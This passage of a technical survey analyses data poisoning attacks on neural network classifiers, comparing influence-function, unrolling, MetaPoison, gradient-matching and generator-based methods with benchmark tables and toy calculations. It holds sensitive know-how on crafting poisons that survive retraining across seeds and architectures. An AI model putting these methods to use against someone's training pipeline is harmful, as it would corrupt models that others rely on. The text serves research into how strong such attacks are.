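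The table shows how well influence estimates predicted changes in test loss on MNIST under three definitions of the true change. It uses Pearson correlation, which reflects the size of the changes as well as their order.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
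| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 training examples for each network, so even correlations of 0.4 in either direction could be due to chance. The correlations in the last column are too high to be due to chance.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this interpretation to justify influence estimates for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) repeats it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

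The proximal Bregman response is useful for finding mislabeled examples, because that task needs a ranking rather than an accurate prediction of the retrained model. Bae and colleagues list data poisoning as another use. But if the victim trains from scratch, nothing keeps the new model close to the attacker's surrogate.

The effect of removing a training example can depend on whether the model is retrained from scratch or trained further from its current weights. Suppose a linear model with two weights starts at $(0,0)$, trains on the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with correct answer 1, and reaches the weights $(1,1)$. It fits both examples perfectly, so the gradient on each is zero, and the influence function predicts that removing $(0,1)$ will change nothing. Continued training without that example leaves the weights at $(1,1)$, as predicted, but retraining from $(0,0)$ gives $(1,0)$,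 and the prediction on $(0,1)$ falls from 1 to 0.

The response is more relevant if the victim only briefly fine-tunes a pretrained model that the attacker also has, because the victim then starts from known weights and stays close to them. Koh and Liang's setting was even more favorable because convexity eliminates the warm-start gap.

### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived influence functions without assuming convexity or a single minimum. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and they aim to predict how removing an example changes that distribution.

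They prove that the response computed by unrolling approaches the influence function as training continues, with the pseudoinverse of the Hessian in place of its inverse. The proof assumes that

- the training loss has a bounded Hessian and the removed example has a bounded gradient, and neither changes too abruptly as the weights move;
- the step sizes shrink toward zero, slowly enough that training can still cover any distance but fast enough that the noise dies out;
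- the weights and the response stay bounded;
- at a local minimum, the removed example doesn't push the weights in a flat direction;
- the curvature in each direction is either exactly zero or larger than some fixed positive number;
- near the minima, training with infinitely small steps converges quickly enough.

The run must also end at a local minimum, because the response would be expected to diverge at a saddle point. These conditions are much weaker than strong convexity, but a victim who stops early or keeps the step size large violates them.

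Even when the assumptions hold, the unrolled response can have an additional part in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run and that influence functions leave out. In a regression experiment on concrete strength, this part barely affected the predictions, and the correlation between unrolling and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training.

The theorem covers giving an example less weight, whereas a poisoner changes the example's contents. Even in the two-weight linear model with a single training example, tilting that example and training from scratch moved the model's weights in the flat direction. Changing how much the example counts can't do that, so an influence function captures none of this movement.

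Mlodozeniec and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that influence functions fail to predict the effect of removing a single example. Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of trained models, so the difference between two runs comes mostly from their random seeds. A low correlation with one retraining can therefore be due to noise, even if the estimate of the average effect is good.

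Averaging retrained models over seeds does show influence functions to be more accurate. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used this averaging in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, where they scored influence functions by how well they ranked random halves of the training set. Their method, ASTRA, starts from a low-compute approximation of the inverse Hessian and refines it over a few hundred steps. It reached correlations of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they also averaged the estimates over several trained models. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the initial approximation alone.

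Much of the improvement came from directions of low curvature. When Wang and colleagues discarded those directions, the correlations fell substantially. Stopping a solver early suppresses the same directions, as damping does. Bae and colleagues had found solver error to be much smaller than the gaps in predicting individual retraining runs. But once averaging removes much of the noise, a better solver can make a visible difference.

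### Computing the exact derivative

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the inverse Hessian by differentiating through the whole training run with respect to the weight of every training example, using REPLAY to keep the storage manageable. This gives the exact derivative for that run. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, the method adds up their derivatives.

They tested this by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted and actual losses on test examples. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, the Spearman correlation was 0.96, while the earlier methods reached about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a pretrained language model with about two billion weights, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The correlation there was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

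This accuracy depended on every retraining using the same initial weights and data order as the original run. It also required a smooth training procedure, meaning one where doubling a small change in the data roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom adjust the procedure, or first train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but an attacker usually can't make a victim do either.

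To explain why the seed matters, they split the prediction error into two parts. Let $f$ be the test loss after training on a given dataset, which varies with the seed, and let $\hat f$ be the prediction. Averaged over seeds,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

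A better method can shrink the reducible error, which is the distance between the prediction and the average outcome. The irreducible error is the variation between seeds, and no prediction made from the data alone can remove it. If half of all seeds give a loss of 0.2 and the other half give 0.4, the best prediction is 0.3, which is always off by 0.1.

Fixing the seed makes the irreducible error zero. This is appropriate for studying how one particular model depends on its data, but the attacker needs poisons that work on a run with an unknown seed. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds would perfectly predict the average outcome. The attacker could average derivatives in the same way, but each seed would require another full training run and backward pass. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, which aim to predict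 average behavior rather than one run.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds, holding each fixed across its own set of retrainings. MAGIC's average correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 examples, the correlation was above 0.99 in both cases.

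Their main concern was the amount of computation. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every test example, and on CIFAR-10 each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. But one pass can give the derivative of any weighted sum of test losses, so they chose a few informative sums and estimated the individual derivatives from those. With 100 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 test images, this gave a correlation of 0.45. An indiscriminate attacker doesn't need this shortcut, because the average validation loss is a single weighted sum, so its derivative takes only one pass.

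### Why poisoning strains the estimates

The tests of MAGIC remove random training examples, whereas a poisoner changes many examples together, often by large amounts, and uses the influence estimate to choose the changes.

Influence functions add up the effects of individual examples, so they miss how poisoned points strengthen or weaken one another. When Bae and colleagues removed more of the training data, linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap widened. In the ten-point example, this interaction hardly matters at small poison fractions. If several identical poisoned points replace the single one, the estimated effect of removing them all is the true effect multiplied by the clean share of the data, so it is only 3% too small when 3% of the data is poisoned. MAGIC's drop from 0.91 to 0.78 suggests that interaction can matter more in a network trained from scratch.

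Large changes can also have effects that can't be predicted from a derivative at the starting point. In the model trained on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, halving the weight of $(0,1)$ makes no difference if training runs long enough, because the model still fits that point eventually. The prediction changes only when the weight reaches zero. Even an exact derivative through a long training run would therefore be close to zero, although removing the point changes the prediction. Koh and Liang kept their changes small and retrained after every step, which takes little compute for a single layer but a lot for a full network.

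An attacker who picks the change with the largest estimated effect also tends to pick one whose effect the formula overestimates. For a random removal, the formula is as likely to underestimate the effect as to overestimate it. The inverse Hessian makes the attacker's problem worse because it multiplies effects by large numbers in low-curvature directions, where damping, early stopping and the training history matter most.

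Suppose one change to a poisoned image pushes the training gradient by 500 units in a direction of curvature 1, while another pushes it by one unit in a direction of curvature 0.001. If the validation loss is equally sensitive to both directions, the influence function formula gives responses of 500 and 1,000, so the attacker chooses the low-curvature change. But if the victim trains for 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.1, the actual responses are 500 and about 95. The formula overstates the effect of the low-curvature change about tenfold, which leads the attacker to choose the weaker change.

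A poor estimate can still be useful. Chen and colleagues show that when the model responds linearly, the correlation in these tests is roughly the cosine of the angle between the estimated and exact derivatives. At a correlation of 0.25, a small step along the estimated direction would achieve about a quarter of the gain of an equally long step along the exact one. This calculation applies to reweighting examples and holds only for small steps. An attacker who repeats such steps without retraining moves further from the weights at which the estimate was computed, and cannot tell when the predicted damage no longer occurs.

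## MetaPoison and transfer to unseen training runs

Even an exact hypergradient describes only one training run. The victim will train with a different seed, so the poisons have to work on runs that the attacker never sees. If $w(D_p, s)$ stands for the weights that training reaches from the seed $s$, the attacker's real objective is an average over seeds:

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{C}}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[L\big(D_{val},\, w(D_p, s)\big)\Big].$$

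In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimizes the average loss on one test image paired with the wrong label they want the model to give it. They don't control the victim's initial weights or data order, but they can sample both by training surrogate models with random seeds.

If the trained weights respond smoothly to the data, the gradient of this average is the average of the hypergradients over all seeds. However, the hypergradient of a single run can point the opposite way. For example, suppose the two-weight model is trained on $(1,t)$, where the attacker chooses $t$. The held-out example is $(0,1)$, and the correct answer to both is 1. Half of all victims start training at $(2,0)$ and the other half at $(-2,0)$. The table gives the held-out loss after training.

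| Value of $t$ | Start at $(2,0)$ | Start at $(-2,0)$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

An attacker whose surrogate starts at $(2,0)$ computes the hypergradient correctly and raises $t$ to 0.1, which increases its loss from 0.50 to 0.60. But the average loss over victims falls to 0.43, so this poison makes the typical victim more accurate.

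Averaging over several surrogates slowly reduces the error. The random part is divided by the square root of the number of networks, so 24 networks cut it about fivefold. Poisons can also easily fit one network's peculiarities, since 500 CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million adjustable pixel values.

### How much the seed changes a network

Networks trained on the same data with different seeds usually have similar overall accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment with 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the best and worst differed by 0.5 points. It also cites a 2023 result that seeds with higher accuracy on one test set did no better on average on another. This suggests that the seed has little effect on how many images a network gets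 right and mostly affects which ones.

Other properties vary far more. The same 2026 paper measured certified robustness, which depends on proofs that small changes to an input can't alter the prediction. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by 83 points. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared language models trained with three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the cases it was at least 0.16. The models tended to have low accuracy on the phenomena with large gaps.

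A targeted attacker cares about one prediction, so changing the random seed can determine whether the attack works even if overall accuracy stays the same.

### MetaPoison's average over networks

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) designed a targeted attack around this average. The attacker slightly alters some training images of one class, such as dogs, without changing their labels. The aim is to make a network trained from scratch on this data classify one particular bird photograph as a dog.

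When Huang and colleagues crafted poisons on a single surrogate network, the poisons overfitted to that network's weights at that epoch, or pass over the training data. They didn't steer newly initialized networks toward the wrong label. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues used 24 surrogates at staggered stages of early training, from newly initialized to about 24 epochs in. Each update to the poisons works as follows:

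- They copy each surrogate and train the copy for two steps on data that includes the poisons.
- They measure how far each copy still is from giving the target image the wrong label, and average this loss over the 24 copies.
- They differentiate the average through the two training steps and adjust the poisoned images.
- They train the original surrogates for one more epoch, and re-initialize any that have reached the end of their schedule.

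The staggering favors poisons that work at many different points in early training, and the re-initialization keeps them from fitting particular starting weights.

With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of attempts, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Against ResNet-20, it caused birds to be classified as dogs in 72% of attempts. Each rate comes from ten target images, with six victim networks trained from scratch for each target. Feature collision, an older method that gives poisoned images nearly the same internal features as the target, never succeeded in this setting. MetaPoison barely affected overall accuracy except when 10% of the training images were poisoned.

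The victim's seed still mattered. For one target bird, Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet-20 networks at each of three poison fractions. Without poison, the networks classified the bird correctly, and with 5% poison almost all of them classified it as a dog. With 0.5% poison, the result depended on the seed. The researchers also crafted six sets of poisons with different random choices and trained 300 victims on each set. About half the victims misclassified the bird in each case, and the six distributions of results were almost identical, so the variation came from the victims' training rather than from the crafting.

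Huang and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Poisons crafted on one network were ineffective, and success rose with the number of networks until it leveled off at around 24. Re-initialization raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Huang and colleagues call this improvement significant, but if each rate comes from 100 victims, the 9-point gap is only about 1.3 standard errors and could be due to chance.

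### Whether two steps are enough

The victim models trained for 200 epochs, or about 80,000 steps, so a two-step unroll covers a tiny part of the run. Huang and colleagues defend this choice by citing Shaban and colleagues' proof that truncation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and Maclaurin and colleagues' warning that numerical error grows with each step. They also argue that the exact gradient for a single run leads to overfitting. On this view, a short unroll acts as a regularizer by keeping the poisons from fitting the details of one run.

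The proof offers little support here because it assumes strong convexity. In flat directions, truncation can miss slow effects.

MetaPoison avoids part of this bias because its short unrolls start from many points early in training. In the two-weight example where training starts from $(0,0)$, the last 50 of 100 steps supplied only 0.005 of a total response of 1, while one-step unrolls from the first 50 steps add up to 0.995. But summing short unrolls overestimates the response in steep directions. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, later training erases almost all of an early push, but a short unroll counts it in full. MetaPoison therefore favors poisons with immediate effects, including some whose effects won't last.

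When Huang and colleagues varied the length of the unroll, one step was clearly worse than two. The success rate stayed about the same between two and nine steps and rose slightly at twelve. If short unrolls prevented overfitting, longer ones should have done worse. The results support the narrower claim that two steps are enough once the attacker averages over many networks. They don't show how a full unroll would compare, because twelve steps are still a tiny part of training and the averaging may already have prevented most of the overfitting.

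The two-step loss was also a poor predictor of the final result. In a test with one target airplane, this loss fell from about 9 to 4 over the first 25 updates and then leveled off. It never fell below zero, the point at which the average surrogate would misclassify the target. Yet victims trained on the poisons misclassified the airplane increasingly often as the attackers continued to 200 updates. The poisons' small effects can add up over a full training run, even if none of them changes the prediction within two steps.

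### Matching gradients on a single surrogate

In a one-step unroll, the training step changes the target's loss under the wrong label, to first order, by minus the step size times the inner product of that loss's gradient and the training gradient. Poisoned images therefore help the attacker if their training gradient points in the same direction as the target's.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, optimize this alignment directly, which they call gradient matching. They take one network trained on clean data, keep its weights $w$ fixed, and minimize

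$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_w \ell(x_t, y_{adv}; w),\; \sum_i \nabla_w \ell(p_i, y_i; w)\Big),$$

where $x_t$ is the target image, $y_{adv}$ is the wrong label, and $p_i$ and $y_i$ are the poisoned images and their labels. The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, which change greatly during training. The method also uses restarts, meaning that the attacker repeats the search from several random alterations and keeps the best-aligned result.

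For each of ten CIFAR-10 targets, Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the training images and trained eight newly initialized ResNet-18 victims. With one surrogate and no data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), the attack succeeded every time. When only the victim used augmentation, the success rate fell to 32.5%. When the attacker also used augmentation during crafting, it rose to 91.25%.

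A single surrogate can therefore be enough for a poison to work on new seeds. The overfitting in MetaPoison must have come partly from how it used its surrogate. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Geiping and colleagues allowed pixel changes twice as large in this test, and MetaPoison also changed colors. The large drop came from a change in the training procedure and mostly disappeared once the attacker anticipated that change.

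Crafting with eight surrogates and no augmentation gave a 78.75% success rate. The published table lists those victims as training without augmentation, but this is probably a mistake, because the caption presents the eight networks as an alternative to augmented crafting. More restarts also raised success, even with one surrogate, and required much less computation than training more networks.

Geiping and colleagues reran MetaPoison on ResNet-18. It succeeded 42.5% of the time, while gradient matching reached 90%. The rerun may have put MetaPoison at a disadvantage because it left out the color changes that Huang and colleagues had tuned the method for. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training, while gradient matching takes about as much as one epoch once the surrogate is trained.

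### New training recipes and architectures

A poison that works on new seeds may still fail on new training recipes or architectures. A new seed changes only the random choices in training, while a new recipe changes settings such as the optimizer, learning rate or augmentation, and a new architecture changes the network itself.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced several attacks in their original settings and then changed one part of the setup at a time. Most of these attacks were designed for victims who fine-tune a pretrained network. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space, and the hidden-trigger attack is a backdoor version of feature collision. Each rate in the table comes from 100 trials.

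| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 69% |
| Pretraining with augmentation and standard optimizer | 51% | 12% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% | 18% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 2% |

Only some of these drops are failures of transfer. In the second row, the feature collision and convex polytope attackers still crafted poisons on the victim's own pretrained network, so the new recipe made the victim harder to poison. Feature collision succeeded only 4% of the time on ResNet-18 even when the attacker apparently had that architecture, so ignorance of the architecture can't explain its 4% in the last row. The convex polytope attack shows a clearer transfer failure, since its poisons were crafted on ResNet-18 and its success rate fell from 88% there to 16% on MobileNetV2.

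Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison in separate experiments. Augmentation and large changes to the learning rate or batch size reduced its success only moderately. Poisons crafted on ResNet-20 worked more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but those crafted on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet-20. On Google's Cloud AutoML service, where users can't see the training recipe or architecture, MetaPoison succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of the images altered.

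Gradient matching transferred less evenly. Geiping and colleagues tested it on Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark for training from scratch, which poisons 1% of the training data and sets a tighter limit on pixel changes. The table's rows show the surrogates used to craft the poison, and its columns show the victim's architecture.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
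| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding more ResNet-18 surrogates helped against new ResNet-18 networks but made almost no difference on the other architectures. Including VGG11 among the surrogates raised success on VGG11 to 35%, but this required the attacker to know about VGG11 in advance. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves report 25% for the single-surrogate attack on MobileNetV2, so results differ between papers even on this standardized test.

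### Optimizing for a neighborhood of weights

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, tried to prepare for unknown training runs without training many surrogates. Their attacker optimizes the poisons for the least favorable weights near a trained surrogate:

$$\min_{D_p}\; \max_{\|v\| \le \rho}\; Q(w_* + v),$$

where $Q$ is the loss on the target with its wrong label, and $\rho$ limits how far the weights can move. In practice they combine this with gradient matching. They move the surrogate's weights a short distance in the direction that most increases $Q$, then compute the target's gradient there.

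This is like pessimistic bilevel optimization, but restricted to a small neighborhood, so the attacker can still do some damage. Networks trained from different seeds usually end up much further apart than the width of that neighborhood.

He et al. crafted poisons on ResNet-18 and then trained victim models on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned. They trained every victim from scratch except a vision transformer, which was pretrained. The mixup recipe trains on blended pairs of images.

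| Victim | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-18 with mixup | 58.4% | 65.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5% | 75.2% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| Vision transformer | 36.2% | 41.5% |

The method improved every result by about 5 to 7 points, including the one where only the seed changed. Moving from ResNet-18 to VGG11 still lowered success by 30 points for ordinary gradient matching and by 32 for the new version. The new version therefore made the poisons stronger in general without closing the gap between architectures.

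The baseline of 73% is also well below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported with the same limit on pixel changes. According to He and colleagues, the difference is due to training length, since they trained victims for 160 epochs instead of 40.

### Easy and hard targets

Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, with a separate attack for each of the nine wrong labels. For each of the 900 attacks, they trained eight victims with different initial weights. The average success rate was 79%, but 17% of the attacks worked less than 40% of the time. Another 59% worked on all eight victims, so for most combinations of image and label, the initial weights made no difference.

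To predict which images would be hard to poison, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and scored each test image by how often the networks classified it correctly across all epochs. Attacks on the 50 plane images with the highest scores succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 94% for the 50 with the lowest scores. For ten high-scoring images, raising the poison fraction from 1% to 5% increased success only from 64% to 73%.

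Even without poison, the network barely classified some of the easy targets correctly. In 1,135 of the 9,000 image-label pairs that Xu and colleagues examined across all ten classes, the clean network already predicted the attacker's label. They excluded these pairs when comparing labels, but if the earlier averages include them, they overstate the poison's effect on easy images. The score was also much less useful for images outside the extremes. For 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it didn't predict success consistently.

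### From one image to the whole test set

An indiscriminate attacker also needs poisons that work on average across training seeds, and poisons crafted on one surrogate can overfit to it in the same way. Averaging over networks and anticipating the victim's augmentation should therefore help here too. But the high success rates of targeted attacks don't carry over, because changing one prediction is much easier than lowering overall accuracy.

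Geiping and colleagues found that poisoning quickly becomes harder as the number of targets grows. With 1% poison, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 16 targets and 4% poison, the rate was 18%, so 2,000 altered images changed about three predictions. Lowering accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set by one percentage point would take 100 additional errors. The targets in these tests were unrelated images and each needed a specific wrong label, whereas an indiscriminate attacker can use any wrong label. Still, Huang and colleagues' indiscriminate version of MetaPoison raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

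An indiscriminate attacker also has to affect test images they have never seen. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of the convex polytope attack fell from 88% to 40%. Poisons this specific to one image are unlikely to change predictions across a whole class. Accurate networks also classify most test images correctly, so causing large damage requires changing many of the predictions that Xu and colleagues found hardest to change.

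He and colleagues report large drops in overall accuracy only for unlearnable examples. When half of the CIFAR-10 images were altered, ResNet-18 still reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 94.8% on clean data.

Variation between seeds explains a failed indiscriminate attack less well than a failed targeted one. Overall accuracy is an average over thousands of images and barely changes with the seed, so a large effect would be visible in any victim run. The seed can still cause problems during crafting, if the attacker computes the hypergradient on a surrogate that responds differently from most victims.

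## Total gradient descent ascent and gradient canceling

The attacks described so far used different datasets, victims and poison fractions, so we can't use their results to determine how much of the gap between convex and deep models comes from the models themselves. In 2022, Lu and colleagues ran several indiscriminate attacks under one protocol. They used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and retrained every victim from scratch on the combined data.

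In experiments on the digits 1 and 7 with the poison fraction fixed at 3%, back-gradient optimization and the support vector machine attack from 2012 both became weaker as the training set grew. Results from the earlier experiments, which used 100 or 1,000 training images, therefore overstate what the same attacks can do to a full dataset.

### One hypergradient for all the poisons

Lu and colleagues also introduced their own attack, *total gradient descent ascent*. The victim updates its weights by gradient descent on the training loss, while the attacker updates the poisons by gradient ascent on the validation loss. The attacker uses the total gradient, which includes the poisons' effect on the weights.

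This is the implicit gradient again. Lu and colleagues solve its linear system, $Hv = \nabla_w L(D_{val}, w)$, with *conjugate gradient*, a method that improves its estimate of $v$ in steps, each of which needs only one product of the Hessian with a vector.

With exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient needs at most as many steps as there are weights, but an attacker has enough compute for only a few. Suppose the Hessian has just two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.001, and the validation gradient is 1 in both. The correct $v$ is $(1, 1000)$. Starting from zero, the first step gives about $(2, 2)$, and the second gives the exact answer. With millions of weights, an estimate from only a few steps misses most of the response in flat directions. The method also relies on the Hessian having no negative curvature, and a network's Hessian may have some.

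The other change concerns the poisons. Earlier attacks optimized their pixels one image at a time. Lu and colleagues instead train a *generator*, a small network that takes a real training image with its label and returns an altered image with the same label. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, the hypergradient is

$$\frac{dL(D_{val}, w)}{d\theta} = -\,v^\top\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial w\,\partial\theta}.$$

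One update to $\theta$ changes every poisoned image together, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisons.

The attack starts with a generator pretrained to reproduce its input and a surrogate pretrained to classify clean data. It then alternates one generator update with 20 steps of surrogate training. Without the generator's pretraining, the damage to the convolutional network fell from 1.11 points to 0.41.

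### The benchmark on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table shows the drop in MNIST test accuracy, in percentage points, and the time each attack took. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.35% | 98.04% | 99.13% |
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7 hours) | −0.03 (13 hours) | −0.42 (63 hours) |
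| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19 hours) | 0.22 (73 hours) | 0.06 (246 hours) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 hours) | 0.37 (239 hours) | 0.09 (2,153 hours) |
| Total gradient descent ascent | 2.79 (1.1 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |

Back-gradient optimization ran for about 90 days and made the convolutional network misclassify about ten more test images. The new attack caused roughly twelve times as many additional errors in three days. On logistic regression, by contrast, the results of all the optimized attacks were within 0.3 points of one another.

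The new, stronger attack shrinks the gap between the models. Back-gradient optimization raised logistic regression's error by 28 times as many percentage points as the convolutional network's, while the new attack raised it by only 2.5 times as many. Relative to each model's starting error, the new attack did more damage to the convolutional network, more than doubling its error from 0.87% to 1.98% while raising logistic regression's by 36%.

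Min-max fails on networks because it maximizes the training loss, which needn't hurt predictions on clean images. When Lu and colleagues gave their own attack this objective, it also had no effect on the networks. The improved version of min-max adds a target model, trained on flipped labels, that the poisons must fit. This target is of little use to the attacker because networks tolerate flipped labels very well. Even with as many mislabeled images as clean ones, the two networks lost only about 0.1 points of accuracy.

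Lu and colleagues left back-gradient optimization out of their CIFAR-10 experiments because it needed too much computation. They included MetaPoison, adapted to lower overall accuracy, with its usual 24 surrogates and two unrolled steps.

| Attack | Convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.44% | 94.95% |
| Label flipping | 68.99% | 94.79% |
| MetaPoison | 68.14% (35 hours) | 92.90% (108 hours) |
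| Total gradient descent ascent | 65.15% (42 hours) | 89.41% (162 hours) |

The paper reports MetaPoison's accuracy drop on the convolutional network as 1.13 points, but the accuracies differ by 1.30. By either figure, the new attack lowered accuracy more than twice as much as MetaPoison did on both networks. To run the new attack on a network as large as ResNet-18, the researchers split the dataset into eight parts and attacked each on its own GPU.

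ResNet-18 lost 5.54 points and the much smaller convolutional network lost 4.29, so the deeper network wasn't more robust here. Both drops exceed the 3% poisoning rate and so meet Suya and colleagues' standard for an effective attack. No attack in the MNIST table meets that standard, even on logistic regression. The dataset seems to matter at least as much as whether the model is convex.

### How much the surrogate has to respond

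Lu and colleagues varied how the surrogate trains during the attack. They ran the first three variations only on logistic regression and the three-layer network. They measured all the drops below by retraining a victim from scratch on the finished poisons.

| Surrogate during the attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 training steps per generator update | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
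| No training | 0.05 | 0.02 | – |
| 1 training step per generator update | 2.38 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 training step per 20 generator updates | 3.06 | 1.71 | – |
| Cold start | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.80 |

If the surrogate never trains on the poisons, the attack does almost no damage, even on logistic regression. The hypergradient is correct, at best, for the first small change to the images. After that, the attacker follows a derivative computed at weights that training on the new poisons would no longer produce. Training the surrogate for even one step per poison update restores most of the attack's effect.

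The largest drops came from updating the generator many times per training step, which takes ten times as much computation as the standard attack. This strengthened the attack on both models, so the standard attack hadn't found the worst poisons for either.

The warm start found better poisons than the cold start on all three models. A warm-started surrogate can retain the effects of discarded poisons, but those effects can't inflate the numbers in the table because every victim starts training from scratch.

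Part of the explanation is that this cold start was weak. It reset the surrogate to the weights trained on clean data, not to random ones, and the published update rule then takes only one gradient step from there, so the surrogate hardly responds to the poisons. The warm-started surrogate keeps training throughout the attack and gets much closer to a model trained on the poisons. The logistic regression result supports this explanation. On a convex model with a unique solution, both starts lead to the same weights if training converges, yet the cold start did 0.38 points less damage (0.28 going by the printed accuracies), probably because training was unfinished. A proper cold start would train a new network after every generator update, which would take far more computation.

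The surrogate also has less room to store old poisons than in dataset distillation, because about 97% of its training data is clean and never changes. A related reason, according to Lu and colleagues, is that the generator doesn't appear to have many more adjustable weights than the problem requires.

### Poisons made for one model and used on another

To test transfer, Lu and colleagues crafted poisons on each of the three MNIST models, then trained all three models on each set of poisons. Rows show the surrogate and columns show the victim.

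| Surrogate | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poisons made for the convolutional network hurt logistic regression more than poisons made for logistic regression itself did. The attacker's search on the convex model had therefore stopped well short of the worst poisons, even though the hypergradient should be most reliable on that model. In 2017, poisons made for a network hurt logistic regression no more than random label flips did, so the stronger attack changed this result too.

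The last row also compares the models on identical poisons, which removes any difference in how well the attacker optimized for each. Logistic regression still lost about three times as many points as the convolutional network, so some of the gap comes from the models themselves. But poisons other than the ones the attacker found might affect the two models differently.

The poisoned images also hint that the search was weak. Poisons for logistic regression looked different from clean digits, while those for the networks looked almost the same. Lu and colleagues suggest that their generator wasn't expressive enough to produce very strong poisons against networks.

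### A better estimate of the curvature

If conjugate gradient stops too early to capture the flat directions, a better approximation to the inverse Hessian should produce stronger poisons. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) tested this in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* by replacing conjugate gradient in the 2022 attack.

KFAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer of a network separately. A layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs has about 615,000 weights, so its part of the Hessian has some 378 billion entries. KFAC approximates this part by combining two matrices of size 784 by 784. One, $A$, records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other, $B$, does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Their combination is the Kronecker product $B \otimes A$, and since

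$$(B \otimes A)^{-1} = B^{-1} \otimes A^{-1},$$

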